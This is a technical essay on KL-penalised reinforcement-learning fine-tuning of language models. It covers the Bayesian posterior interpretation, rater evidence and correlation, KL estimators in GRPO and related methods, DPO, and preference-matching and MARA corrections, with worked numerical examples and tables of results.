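If the rewards have an upper bound, subtracting it from all of them makes exp r a probability without changing the policy. In the four-answer example, the rewards of 0, 1, 1 and 2 become −2, −1, −1 and 0, so a rater accepts A 14% of the time, B and C 37% of the time, and D always. One could sample from the posterior by drawing answers from the base model and keeping those the rater accepts. The rater accepts 28% of the draws, and the accepted answers have the proportions in the λ = 1 row of the earlier table. If the reward has no upper bound, subtracting a constant can't turn exp r into a probability.

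In the paper's example, r is the log probability that a text is inoffensive. The posterior is then the distribution of the base model's texts given that they are inoffensive. In the special case of a yes-or-no check, every acceptance probability is 1 or 0, and conditioning on a pass gives the filtered model.

Nobody can compute P(acceptable) for real text, but by the identity from the previous section every policy π gives a lower bound on it:

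log P(acceptable) ≥ E[r] − KL(π‖p).

The right-hand side is the fine-tuning objective with β = 1, which statisticians call the evidence lower bound. Maximising it over the policies a network can represent is variational inference, a standard method for approximating posteriors. So the penalty and its weight of one follow from the derivation.

Korbak and colleagues see a practical benefit in separating the definition of the target from its approximation. A policy may be bad because the target doesn't capture what people want or because training fails to reach a good target, and the two faults need different repairs. The distinction is useful, but it doesn't depend on Bayes' rule, since any objective with a known optimum allows it.

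### The exponent as an amount of evidence

The derivation gives an exponent of one, but practitioners use many values. Korbak and colleagues set β to 1 and say that any other value can be absorbed into the reward. This does not settle what a larger reward means.

One answer is that λ counts observations. Suppose that n raters judge a response independently, each accepting it with probability exp r(y). The probability that all of them accept is

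exp r(y) × … × exp r(y) = exp(n·r(y)),

so conditioning on unanimous acceptance gives p·q^n, and λ = n. "Independently" means that once the response is given, one rater's verdict carries no information about another's. Genest and Schervish (1985), in *Modeling Expert Judgments for Bayesian Updating*, derived a product formula for combining experts under a similar assumption.

The rows for λ = 1, 2 and 4 in the earlier table are therefore the posteriors after one, two and four acceptances. The verdicts can also arrive one at a time, with the posterior after each serving as the prior for the next. In *Dual Boundary Condition Inference*, Razo and Cohen (2026) note that, in general, multiplying k times by the same factor raises that factor to the power k. In *Aligning language models with human preferences*, Korbak (2024) recommends thinking of a model's whole development this way, with each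 stage of training or prompting conditioning on further evidence about what people want.

Each additional rater adds the reward gap r(a) − r(b) to the log-odds of response a over response b. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) describes log-odds as units of the strength of evidence. For the two 100-token responses in the previous section, nineteen unanimous raters would make the better one more probable. A KL coefficient of 0.1 corresponds to ten raters, and one of 0.001 to a thousand.

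The count only works for acceptances. A rejection has probability 1 − exp r(y), which is not a power of exp r(y), so a mixed verdict doesn't produce a product policy with a smaller exponent. A rejection also makes the result depend on any constant added to all the rewards, which normally cancels. If D's reward is zero, raters always accept it, so a single rejection rules it out. If all four rewards are one point lower, raters accept D only 37% of the time, and a rejection doesn't rule it out. Comparisons fit both cases equally well because they only determine reward differences. We should also expect mixed verdicts from people, since pairs of annotators agreed on 68% and 72% of comparisons in two studies that Korbak and colleagues cite.

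### Correlated evidence

If the second rater copies the first, the probability that both accept is exp r(y), and the second verdict adds no evidence. Most real cases fall between copying and independence. *Predicting Only from Selected Evidence* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) works out a simple case as part of designing a system that diagnoses brain disorders from electrical recordings.

An unknown number z has a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 1. Two experts each measure z with normally distributed errors of variance σ², and the correlation between their errors is ρ. The average of the two measurements has an error variance of σ²(1 + ρ)/2, so the precision of the correct posterior, meaning one over its variance, is

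1 + 2/(σ²(1 + ρ)).

Multiplying the prior by both experts' likelihoods, each raised to the power λ, gives a precision of 1 + 2λ/σ². The two agree when

λ = 1/(1 + ρ).

The correct exponent is 1 for independent errors and falls towards ½ as the two measurements become copies of each other. With σ = 1 and ρ = 0.5, the exponent is ⅔ and the correct precision is 2.33, so the plain product, with a precision of 3, is overconfident. This argument is about calibration, and the paper's trained networks are not exact likelihoods.

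The same calculation for n equally correlated experts gives a combined weight of n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), which never exceeds 1/ρ. With ρ = 0.1, ten experts carry the weight of 5.3 independent ones, and a thousand carry the weight of 9.9. Acceptance verdicts are not normally distributed measurements, so these numbers don't carry over directly to λ, but they show how quickly the benefit of adding experts can shrink when the experts are modestly correlated.

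Annotators have many reasons to make the same mistakes. They follow the same guidelines, and Korbak and colleagues note that most RLHF studies recruited them only from the United States, or from the United States and Southeast Asia. More importantly, a reward model gives one score per response, and the exponent multiplies that score and any error in it. Collecting more comparisons makes the estimate of r more accurate but doesn't make r larger. Going from λ = 1 to λ = 10 therefore counts one estimate ten times, whereas the Bayesian reading requires nine more independent judgments.

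### Does the base model share evidence with the reward?

Double counting can also occur between p and q, and the literature on opinion pools has a precise test for it. When a group learns something new, each member can update before the group pools the results, or the group can pool first and update the pooled distribution. A pool that gives the same answer either way is called externally Bayesian, a name that Genest, McConway and Schervish (1986), in *Characterization of Externally Bayesian Pooling Operators*, credit to Madansky. Genest (1984), in *A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups*, proved that, under regularity conditions, the only such pool is the logarithmic one with non-negative weights that sum to one.

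The sum of the weights matters because, if every member multiplies their distribution by the same likelihood L, the pool is multiplied by L raised to that sum. In the policy p·q^λ the weights are 1 and λ, so a common update enters as L^(1+λ). That equals L for every L only when λ = 0, and then the preference term has no influence. For example, suppose new evidence favours one response over another by three to one. Updating both p and q and then multiplying them at λ = 1 changes the odds by a factor of nine, whereas updating the product directly changes them by a factor of three.

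Whether this is a defect depends on where the information comes from. Razo and Cohen compare rules that give both inputs the same exponent, and find that algebra alone doesn't determine its value. If the inputs are two opinions on the same question, pooling identical opinions should return that same opinion, which requires exponents of ½. If they are separately supplied factors, a neutral factor should leave the other one unchanged, which requires exponents of 1. Fine-tuning looks more like the second case, because a constant reward is neutral and should leave the base model unchanged. *Joining and splitting models with Markov melding* (2016) likewise notes that the externally Bayesian test doesn't apply when combining likelihoods from distinct data. A pool whose weights sum to one averages the strength of the evidence, as *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* explains, so it would waste information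 if the two sources were separate.

*A theory of Bayesian groups* (Dietrich 2019) proves theorems about this distinction for graded evidence, which makes some possibilities more likely without excluding any. The weights must sum to one if everyone in the group learns the evidence, and each weight must equal one if only one member learns it, so no pooling rule handles both cases. The theorems also assume, roughly, that a group of completely undecided members stays undecided. For yes-or-no evidence, any positive weights work. *Composite Bayesian inference* (2015) makes the same point about eliminating possibilities. A developer who bans certain responses outright can therefore apply the ban to p and q separately or to the finished product with the same result, whatever the value of λ.

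For graded preferences, then, it matters whether p and q learned from the same evidence, and at least in part they did. Text on the Internet is full of praise, criticism and examples of good writing, and Korbak himself argues that its distribution carries much information about implicit human preferences. The reward model usually starts as a language model too, so both factors may share the same tendencies. Razo and Cohen warn that multiplying two posteriors generally counts their shared prior twice. Dividing by the shared part s, giving p·q/s, would correct this, but s would have to contain exactly what both models learned from the same sources, and it is hard to see how anyone could measure that.

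### Is a trained reward a likelihood?

The derivation assumes that exp r is the probability of acceptance, but a typical reward model learns how often one response beats another. Winning a comparison is a real observation, and the Bradley–Terry formula gives its likelihood.

In the four-answer example, conditioning the base model on a win against an opponent with a reward of 1 gives A 34%, B 38%, C 19% and D 9%. The product at λ = 1 gives D twice as much. The two distributions agree only when the opponent is far better than any response under consideration, because the denominator of the formula is then nearly constant and the chance of winning is almost proportional to exp r(y). The product can therefore be read as conditioning on a series of unlikely victories, but annotators don't usually make such comparisons. Korbak and colleagues describe exponentiating the reward as the standard way,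 though not the only one, to turn it into a distribution.

The way β is chosen also departs from a textbook Bayesian analysis, where the likelihood describes how the data arose and the analyst doesn't adjust it to get a better posterior. Practitioners usually try several values of β and keep the one whose policy performs best. Korbak and colleagues admit that their perspective offers limited guidance on such settings, and Korbak observes that the target of RLHF is implicit and depends on β. One can defend tuning β as calibration, in which the exponent reflects how far to trust the reward model. But a tuned value is a fitted weight, so an exponent of 10 no longer means that there were ten verdicts.

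### The prior as protection

Some researchers value the Bayesian reading because it gives fine-tuning a definite meaning even if the numbers are approximate. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) treat a language model as a predictor of what text would appear under given circumstances. Prompting asks for a prediction given some opening text, and they suggest that reinforcement learning with a KL penalty can similarly extract predictions given some condition. The penalty keeps the model close to the distribution it learned, which is an obvious aim for a predictor. They are unsure whether models still fit this description after RLHF. Korbak similarly holds that the ideal result of RLHF is a conditional distribution, but that it's a stronger claim to say trained models in practice are best understood as conditional models.

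Hubinger and colleagues stress that one can condition a predictor on observations but not directly on facts. A rater's acceptance is an observation, and both a correct answer and a convincing wrong one can produce it. If the two are equally convincing, the posterior keeps the base model's ratio between them, and adding raters who are fooled in the same way doesn't change that ratio.

Critics reply that one should write a better reward, which can include variety if one wants it, and then maximise it. Korbak answers that "we will never be certain if we have the right reward function". People struggle to specify what they want from a highly capable system, and the system may find unexpected ways to score well. Reward models also have adversarial examples, inputs that receive high scores for the wrong reasons. He thinks staying close to human text could keep a system's behaviour understandable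 and prevent actions that no human would consider.

This is a reason for keeping the base model in the product, but uncertainty about the reward doesn't by itself make a Bayesian update cautious. If one response certainly has a reward of −1 and another has a reward of 0 or −2 with equal probability, their mean rewards are the same, but their acceptance probabilities are 37% and 57%, so the update favours the response with the uncertain reward. Any caution has to come from the base model giving such responses a low probability. The reply also differs from the original argument, which was against maximising even a perfect reward. Someone who accepts the base model only as protection against an imperfect reward could relax it as rewards improve, but under the original argument it would remain part of the goal.

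## The base model as a constraint on reward maximisation

In the working view behind standard fine-tuning, the goal is high reward rather than a posterior, and the KL penalty is a tool to stop training from going wrong. Several researchers defended this view in online replies to Korbak and colleagues, who hold that reinforcement learning is an inadequate framework for fine-tuning language models. They agreed that choosing a target and approximating it are separate problems, but disputed the choice of target because they saw staying close to the original distribution as a shortcut.

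### Asking for variety in the reward

Reward maximisation without a penalty leads to a policy that always gives the highest-scoring response, and the critics see nothing wrong with that. They argue that a model should usually give the answer that looks best given the available information, just as a route planner should return the shortest route rather than a random one of the ten shortest.

If someone wants ten different drafts, the reward should favour variety. Scoring each draft separately doesn't, because ten copies of the best draft would score highest. Each draft's reward has to depend on the other drafts too. For instance, the ten could be scored as a set, or each attempt at a problem could be scored on the condition that the earlier attempts failed. Under the second scheme, a repeated attempt earns nothing, so even a deterministic policy would vary its attempts, provided it could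 see the earlier ones. The base model's probabilities reflect how often people have written things on the web, and there is no particular reason why ten samples from it should be the ten most useful drafts. The critics conceded that rewards of this kind are hard to build, and that matching the base model may serve as a substitute for now.

The disagreement partly depends on what the model is for. If it searches databases, runs programs and reacts to the results, pretraining on text is mostly a way to get a model that makes good decisions, and staying close to the text distribution matters only if it improves those decisions. For a predictor of the kind Hubinger and colleagues describe, staying close to that distribution is a goal in itself.

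### What the penalty is supposed to do

Writing out the KL divergence splits the penalty into two bonuses:

−β·KL(π‖p) = β·H(π) + β·E[log p(y)].

The first term rewards the policy for staying spread out, and the second rewards it for responses to which the base model assigns high probability. These terms correspond roughly to the two uses the critics see for the penalty.

One use of the base-model constraint is to maintain exploration. The policy generates its own training data, so training can't reinforce a response that the policy never samples. *Entropy-preserving reinforcement learning* (Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues, 2026) shows that many common training algorithms reduce entropy as they run, which leaves the policy with fewer and fewer alternatives to learn from.

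The policy can also move to new kinds of response faster than annotators can compare them, in which case its reward comes from the reward model's extrapolations. In a reply reproduced in *Aligning language models at Anthropic*, Korbak also argues for staying near web text because the reward model then has to be accurate only on that kind of text. How well the penalty protects against a wrong reward is a separate empirical question.

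Neither use of the penalty requires the policy to end up at p·q^λ. An entropy bonus also preserves exploration, and small steps or early stopping control the pace. One of the replies pointed out that, with a well-tuned training algorithm, engineers could remove the penalty. On this view, the penalty is justified only if it improves results, and training details that the ideal formula leaves out may matter as much as β.

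### The standard procedure

Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, cite a 2019 paper by Ziegler and colleagues, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, for the KL penalty. The procedure that grew out of such work has five steps:

1. Train a reward model on comparisons, or write an automatic check.
2. Draw responses to a batch of prompts from the current policy.
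3. Score each response, and subtract β·log(π/p) for every token, where π and p are the token's probabilities under the policy and the base model.
4. Subtract a baseline, such as the mean score of other responses to the same prompt. The result is called the advantage.
5. Adjust the network's weights so that responses with a positive advantage become more probable and the others less probable. Return to step 2.

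If the policy gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the base model gives it 0.3, the penalty at β = 0.1 is 0.1·log 2, or about 0.07. A token that the policy has made less likely gets a bonus. The log ratios for all tokens in the response sum to log[π(y)/p(y)], and the average of that sum over the policy's own responses is the KL divergence. Lambert also describes the penalty as an estimate from tokens that the trained model samples and the reference model scores.

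The product is the point where this procedure has nothing left to do. Taking the logarithm of the target distribution and rearranging gives

r(y) − β·log[π(y)/p(y)] = β·log Z,

so every response has the same penalised score. In the four-answer example with λ = 1, that score is 0.74 for the useless answer A as well as for the best answer D. No response has an advantage over any other.

In 2022 the usual algorithm for RLHF was proximal policy optimisation (PPO), with the penalty included in the reward. PPO compares the policy with the slightly older version that generated the batch, and stops reinforcing a token once its probability has changed by more than a set fraction. This limits each step but not the total distance from the base model. Much training on mathematics and code now uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024. GRPO draws a group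 of responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's reward, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. It adds the penalty directly to the loss.

Dividing the reward by its standard deviation changes the exponent. If half the responses to a prompt pass a yes-or-no check, the standard deviation is 0.5, so the gap between a pass and a failure becomes 2. If a tenth of the responses to another prompt pass, the gap becomes 3.3. A β of 0.1 gives an exponent of 20 for the first prompt and 33 for the second, and both exponents change as the pass rates do.

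### How long training runs

Engineers stop training at a step count or when validation scores peak, and the policy may then be far from the target. An idealised update shows how far. Suppose that each small step multiplies the probability of every response by exp(η × penalised score) and rescales, where η is the learning rate. Starting from the base model, the policy is then a product p·q^λ at every moment, and each step adds η·(1 − βλ) to the exponent. If t is the learning rate times the number of steps, the exponent after many small steps is

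λ(t) = (1 − e^(−βt))/β.

| β | λ at t = 1 | λ at t = 10 | λ at t = 100 | Final λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no penalty) | 1.0 | 10 | 100 | no limit |
| 0.001 | 1.0 | 10 | 95 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 6.3 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 0.63 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1 |

The penalty makes little difference until t is comparable to 1/β. With β = 0.001, a run that ends at t = 10 gives practically the same policy as one without any penalty, and halving the learning rate halves the exponent. In short runs with weak penalties, the result therefore depends mainly on the step count and the learning rate, and little on the reported β.

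Some recipes also replace the reference model during training. *ARMOR* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) periodically resets it to the current policy. If each round reached its target before the reset, k rounds would produce p·q^(kλ), so β would limit the change per round but not the total.

Real training only approximates this path. An ordinary gradient step changes frequent responses faster than rare ones, and all responses share the same network weights, so changing one changes others. The policy can therefore leave the family of products even when its mean reward rises as expected.

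### Estimating the penalty

Training has to estimate the KL divergence from samples. Let u = p/π be the ratio of a sampled token's probabilities under the base model and the policy. Two estimators are common:

K1 = −log u, K3 = u − 1 − log u.

K1 and K3 both average to the KL divergence under the policy, because u averages to 1. Suppose there are two possible tokens, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 under the policy and 0.3 and 0.7 under the base model. K1 is 0.69 for the first token and −0.56 for the second, while K3 is 0.193 and 0.190. Both average 0.192, but K3 varies far less, which is why many engineers prefer it.

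A good estimate of the divergence does not guarantee a good estimate of its gradient. The divergence is an average over tokens sampled from the policy, so changing the policy changes both the estimator's value at each token and how often that token is sampled. Putting the estimator in the loss captures only the first effect, and putting it in the reward captures only the second. Shah and colleagues work out the average effect of each combination of estimator and placement when the policy trains on its own fresh samples. They also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems with β between 0.05 and 1.

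| Estimator and place | What training penalises on average | Result |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in reward | KL(π‖p), as intended | stable, best scores |
| K1 in loss | nothing | unstable in several runs |
| K3 in reward | KL(π‖p) minus a token-level KL(p‖π) | partial or complete collapse at every β |
| K3 in loss | a token-level KL(p‖π) | stable, lower scores |

Shah and colleagues attribute the collapse in the third row to high bias and variance. The formula suggests how bias could cause it. Near the base model, the two divergences nearly cancel. In the two-token example, K3 penalises both tokens almost equally, so only 0.2% of the intended pull towards the base model remains. Further away, KL(p‖π) can grow without limit, so subtracting it can turn the penalty into a reward for making the base model's usual outputs unlikely.

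K3 in the loss is the usual choice with GRPO. It trains stably, but towards something other than the product. For one-token responses, the best policy under a forward penalty is

π(y) = β·p(y)/(c − r(y)),

where the constant c makes the probabilities sum to one. In the four-answer example with β = 1, D gets 37% instead of the product's 18%. With β = 0.25, A keeps 6%, whereas the product leaves it 0.3%. A given β therefore means different things in two programs that place the penalty differently.

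At β = 0.05, the Qwen model scored higher with K1 in the reward than with K3 in the loss, by an average of 6% in relative terms on mathematics tests and 19% on college physics, chemistry and biology. For the Llama model, the gain was larger on mathematics (16%) than on the sciences (4%). K1 in the reward did better in each case, but two models are too few to say which subjects should benefit more. In both stable configurations, lower values of β gave higher scores.

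### Training without the penalty

DAPO (Yu and colleagues, 2025), Dr. GRPO (Liu and colleagues, 2025) and GSPO, three well-known successors of GRPO, omit the penalty. Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026) report in *PrAg-PO* that these methods' designers argue the penalty may limit reasoning by keeping the model too close to its starting point. Lu and colleagues call the omission common practice and also leave the penalty out. When others keep it, it can be very weak. For example, Huang and colleagues give β = 0.001 for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

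The RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* states explicitly that reward maximisation is equivalent to approaching a reward-tilted reference model only while the penalty is on. Without the penalty, the idealised update still passes through products, with λ = t, but there is no finite exponent at which training would stop. For a yes-or-no reward, the update approaches the filtered model. *Lecture 10* also holds that training on the policy's own samples favours solutions with a small KL divergence even without a penalty.

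It is unclear from benchmark scores whether dropping the penalty helps. In a comparison by Lu and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averages 42.6% over five sets of mathematics problems after GRPO, 44.1% after DAPO and 42.1% after Dr. GRPO. For a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the averages are 52.8%, 54.4% and 56.0% respectively. DAPO also changes the limits on each step, how prompts are selected and how the loss is averaged over tokens, so its lead over GRPO can't be attributed to the missing penalty.

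Huang and colleagues tested the penalty more directly. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DAPO until its score on the AIME 2024 competition problems peaked, then continued from that checkpoint with different penalties for moving away from it. Without a penalty, the score fell at once, although the reward on the training problems kept rising. Setting β to 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1 only delayed the fall. With β = 1, the score stayed stable but stopped improving. Penalising movement away from the original base model instead made performance deteriorate rapidly.

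They explain the failure by the direction of the divergence: the reverse KL lets the policy drop good solutions with little penalty and settle on a few shortcuts. After 100 steps, stronger penalties had indeed reduced KL(π‖p) much more than KL(p‖π). But their main runs used K3 in the loss, which on average penalises a forward divergence, so the mode-seeking explanation doesn't fully fit those runs. The policy may still have dropped solutions because the penalty compares next-token probabilities only after openings that the policy itself writes, so it can't preserve a solution whose first lines the policy has stopped producing. The same pattern appeared with a squared estimator that gives an unbiased gradient, so K3 alone doesn't account for the result.

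Their remedy adds one correct response, sampled from the reference model, to each group and optimises a mixture of the policy and the reference. This prevented the decline in their experiments. A penalty is evidently not the only way to use a reference model, and the sampled response directly keeps a known solution in the training data. Lu and colleagues used no reference model and delayed collapse by varying the instructions that accompany each problem.

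The clearest case for keeping the penalty comes from asynchronous training, which speeds up large runs by using responses from a policy that is several updates old. Shah and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on an arithmetic game with delays of 5, 10 and 20 updates. Runs without a penalty were unstable, while K1 in the reward and K3 in the loss both stabilised training at β = 0.005. A penalty this small, which corresponds to an exponent of 1/β = 200, hardly restrains the ideal policy, so it probably helps by changing the path of training rather than the end point. This is the working view's justification for the penalty, and it gives no particular support to treating the base model's proportions as a goal.

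### Reading a reward off a policy

The equation for the target can also run backwards. Solving it for the reward gives

r(y) = β·log[π(y)/p(y)] + β·log Z.

Any policy is thus optimal for some reward, as long as it never gives a response that the base model can't. The last term cancels when one reward is subtracted from another. For the λ = 1 policy in the four-answer example, the formula gives the correct difference between the rewards of D and A, log(0.177/0.05) − log(0.239/0.50) = 2.0.

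Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses this to skip the reward model. It inserts the difference into the Bradley–Terry formula,

P(a preferred to b) = σ(β·log[π(a)/p(a)] − β·log[π(b)/p(b)]),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and adjusts π to make the annotators' recorded choices as probable as possible. Training needs only the comparisons and the two models' probabilities for the compared responses. It doesn't sample from the policy, so the estimators above play no part.

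In Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, the claim is that the two methods are equivalent only if the ideal policy gives each preferred response a higher probability than its rejected rival. By the ratio rule, this requires

log[p(a)/p(b)] > −λ·[r(a) − r(b)]

for every pair in which annotators prefer a. If the base model favours b too strongly, a policy can reduce the DPO loss by favouring b less than the base model does, while still writing b more often than a.

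In the earlier example of two 100-token responses, the base model favours the worse one by 18.2 in log-odds, and the better one's reward is one point higher. With β = 0.1, the ideal policy shifts the log-odds by 10 towards the better response but still favours the worse one by 8.2. DPO recovers the correct 73% preference from this policy, even though the policy generates the worse response about 3,600 times as often as the better one. A falling DPO loss is therefore poor evidence that a model generates what annotators prefer.

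The substitution behind DPO is valid whichever response the ideal policy favours, so the paper's stronger conclusion, that the two methods then optimise fundamentally different objectives, does not follow. If annotators choose according to Bradley–Terry, there are enough comparisons, and the policy can take any form, the DPO loss is lowest when the log-odds have moved by exactly λ times the reward gap, as in reward-based training. Yang and colleagues concede that the ideal RLHF policy also prefers the rejected response in the failing case. The failure comes from the target that both methods share, or from a β too large for the base model. Their alternative adds constraints that favour or enforce the preferred order, so the resulting policy is no longer just the product of the base model and a preference term.

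The two methods can still produce different policies on real data. If annotators judge each pair only once, the data show which response won but not that it would win 73% of the time, so the loss keeps falling as the gap between the two responses widens. Yang and colleagues cite a 2024 finding by Fisch and colleagues that the rewards implied by DPO tend towards infinity, often leaving even preferred responses with almost no probability. This can happen because the loss depends only on the ratio between the two responses, so both can become rare while probability shifts to texts that no annotator has compared. Reward-based training samples from its policy and would at least score such texts, although the reward model may score them inaccurately.

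## The case against letting the base model rank equally good answers

In the four-answer example, people rate B and C equally, yet the product policy writes B twice as often as C at every exponent, only because the base model did so before fine-tuning. On the Bayesian reading, this is what a prior does, and on the working view it is a side effect of a useful penalty. Some researchers instead regard it as a bias that training should remove, and have proposed objectives whose ideal policy doesn't have it.

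### Matching preferences in proportion

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, consider questions with no single correct answer. For instance, a restaurant chain deciding between a vegan dish and a spicy meat dish needs to know whether its customers split 90 to 10 or 20 to 80. The paper's goal, called preference matching, is a policy that writes responses in the proportions in which people prefer them. If 60% of people prefer answer a to answer b, a should make up 60% of the cases in which the policy writes either. Applied to all responses, this means π = q.

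The product usually fails to generate answers in proportion to people's preferences, even when the reward is exactly right. Suppose people prefer answer a to answer b 60% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of log 1.5, or 0.41. If the base model writes b four times as often as a, the product with an exponent of λ = 1 on the preference term gives a only 27% of the pair's combined probability. Raising the exponent to 4.4 would bring a up to 60%, but it would also turn a 60% preference into 86% for any pair that is equally likely under the base model, so no single exponent gives the right proportions for both pairs.

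Replacing the KL penalty with a bonus of −log π(y) gives the desired policy. The reward equals log q plus a constant K, so

E[r − log π] = K − KL(π‖q),

which is largest when π = q. In terms of the two exponents, α is 0 and λ is 1. Since the mean of −log π is the entropy, the objective is just reward plus entropy.

Xiao and colleagues also show that essentially no other bonus works. Suppose that the bonus is some function R of the response's own probability. At the best policy, moving a little probability from one response to another can't help, so r + R(π) + πR′(π) must be the same for all responses. If the best policy is q, then r is log π plus a constant, and therefore

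R(π) + πR′(π) = −log π + constant.

The left-hand side is the derivative of πR(π). Integrating and dividing by π gives

R(π) = −log π + C₁ + C₂/π.

The constant C₁ adds the same amount to every policy's score, and so does C₂/π, because its mean under the policy is C₂ times the number of responses. Only −log π affects the result, and its weight must be one, because a weight of τ would make the policy proportional to q^(1/τ). The usual penalty at β = 1 contains the same −log π but adds log p(y), which causes the bias. Xiao and colleagues show that replacing the KL divergence with other divergences from a broad family doesn't remove this bias.

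### A conditional version for text

On text, the plain version can fail badly. When Xiao and colleagues used it to fine-tune the small language model OPT-1.3B, the perplexity was 2,344, compared with about 7 after standard fine-tuning. A perplexity of 2,344 means the model gave a typical token a probability of about 1 in 2,344. Llama-2-7B did better, at 7.15 against 5.48, but one of its samples degenerates into repeating the word "thank".

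The number of possible strings explains the failure. If only one string in 10^30 is sensible, the rewards of sensible strings would have to exceed those of nonsense by about 69 points for the sensible strings to get even half the probability under q. The reward model never learns to score nonsense that low, because annotators compare responses that a language model wrote.

The authors therefore propose a conditional version, which uses the base model to decide which responses count as natural language. It sets a cut-off c (which they call α, although it has nothing to do with the base exponent). Responses with p(y) ≥ c get the bonus −log π, and all others get the usual −log(π/p). The ideal policy is then

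π(y) ∝ exp r(y) if p(y) ≥ c, and π(y) ∝ p(y)·exp r(y) if p(y) < c.

The base exponent is 0 above the cut-off and 1 below it. The experiments use cut-offs of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. At most three complete responses to a prompt can each have a probability of 0.3 or more, so the cut-off presumably applies to single tokens. In that case, the base model penalises each unlikely token and doesn't rank the likely ones.

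To measure the mismatch, Xiao and colleagues generated two responses to each test prompt and compared the policy's relative probabilities for them with the reward model's win probabilities. The mismatch is the mean KL divergence between the two. For Llama-2-7B at β = 1 they report:

| Cut-off | Mismatch | Mean length | Perplexity | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.71 | 256 | 10.73 | 0.56 |
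| 0.3 | 1.57 | 254 | 5.64 | 0.79 |
| 0.5 | 1.62 | 227 | 5.08 | 0.96 |
| Standard penalty | 2.23 | 108 | 4.82 | 1.05 |

The best cut-off reduces the mismatch by 30% here, and by 13% to 41% across both models and three values of β. The remaining mismatch is large. If the reward model scored two responses equally, a policy that put all its probability on one of them would have a mismatch of only 0.69. A mean of 1.57 suggests that the policy often puts nearly all its probability on the response that the reward model ranks lower.

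The measure compares individual strings, which is part of the trouble. A string's probability shrinks with every token, so two responses of different lengths usually have very different probabilities, whatever people think of them. Xiao and colleagues suspect that length is a cause of the extreme ratios. The conditional policies also produce responses about twice as long, with lower entropy than standard fine-tuning, which is strange for a method based on an entropy bonus. Xiao and colleagues suggest that training concentrates on responses above the cut-off.

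### Equal probability for equally good answers

GX-Chen and colleagues instead want every high-reward response to have a similarly high probability, and they object to two features of the product.

At a very small β, the policy gives the top-scoring answer practically every time, even if its lead is noise in the reward model, because reward gaps have an exponential effect. Among equally rewarded answers, however, the base model's ratios survive, so an unusual answer stays unusual. More exploration can't change this, because those ratios are part of the target distribution.

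*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the KL-penalised optimum gives every answer a probability above zero if the base model does, and presents this as a guarantee against mode collapse. The theorem is correct, but a probability above zero can still be too small to matter in practice. In the four-answer example at β = 0.01, answer C keeps a probability of about 10^(−43).

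The condition for two answers to be equally likely follows from the ratio rule. Setting the log-odds to zero gives

r(b) − r(a) = β·[log p(a) − log p(b)].

To be as likely as the common answer, the rarer answer needs a reward that is higher by β times the gap in base log probability. GX-Chen and colleagues checked this with a small policy over 100 tokens. The common tokens had a reward of 0.75 and a base log probability of −4.05 each, while the rarer tokens had a reward of 1 and a base log probability of −5.95 each. The policy should therefore switch to the rarer, better group when β falls below 0.25/1.90, or about 0.13. In their runs, it switched as β fell from 0.15 to 0.10.

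The same method can make answers B and C equally likely. B is twice as probable as C under the base model, so at β = 1 C's reward must exceed B's by log 2, or 0.69. Raising C's reward from 1 to 1.69 changes the four answers' probabilities from 24%, 39%, 19% and 18% to 20%, 33%, 33% and 15%. At β = 0.1, a bonus of 0.07 would be enough.

### Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation

GX-Chen and colleagues turn this condition into a training method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA). It changes the rewards in each batch and leaves the rest of the training algorithm alone:

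1. Draw responses from the current policy and score them.
2. Choose a threshold for a good response. For an automatic check, this can be a fixed value. For a reward model, it can be an upper percentile of the batch.
3. Among the good responses, choose the one with the highest base probability as the anchor z.
4. Replace the reward of each good response y with r(z) + β·[log p(z) − log p(y)]. Leave the other rewards unchanged.
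5. Update the policy with the new rewards and the usual KL penalty.

Substituting the new reward into the product formula shows why it works. The weight of a good response becomes

p(y)·exp(r(z)/β)·p(z)/p(y) = p(z)·exp(r(z)/β).

A good response's own base probability cancels, so all good responses have equal weight. Responses below the threshold keep their old weights. MARA therefore uses a reward threshold to set where the base model stops ranking responses, whereas Xiao and colleagues use a base-probability threshold.

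In the four-answer example with β = 1 and a threshold of one point, B is the anchor. The new rewards are 1.69 for C and 2.79 for D, and the policy gives A a probability of 17% and each of the others 28%. D loses its advantage over B and C because MARA also ignores differences in reward above the threshold. At β = 0.25, MARA's mean true reward is 1.32, compared with 1.85 for the ordinary product. MARA is a good choice if differences above the threshold are mostly noise, but a poor one if D really is twice as good.

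### Random numbers, chat and molecules

The theory describes the end point of training, so GX-Chen and colleagues tested whether the correction also helps runs that stop earlier. In the simplest test, they asked Qwen2.5-3B to choose 1 or 2 uniformly at random and rewarded either number if it was correctly formatted. Across a range of β values and random seeds, standard training usually reached a reward of about 1, but all but one run ended up giving only one number, mostly 1, which the base model prefers. With MARA, many runs gave both numbers almost equally often without losing accuracy. This supports the correction, although a policy that gives only one number is more extreme than the ideal product, which keeps the base model's ratio between the two.

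They next trained Qwen3-1.7B on 10,000 real chat conversations with a reward model. They added MARA to RLOO, an algorithm that compares each response with others to the same prompt. For evaluation, they generated ten responses to each prompt in a separate set and scored them with a different reward model.

| Training | Reward | Distinct kinds of response | Semantic diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.17 | 4.01 | 0.220 |
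| GRPO | 1.32 | 3.96 | 0.193 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 3.88 | 0.192 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 1.45 | 4.14 | 0.186 |
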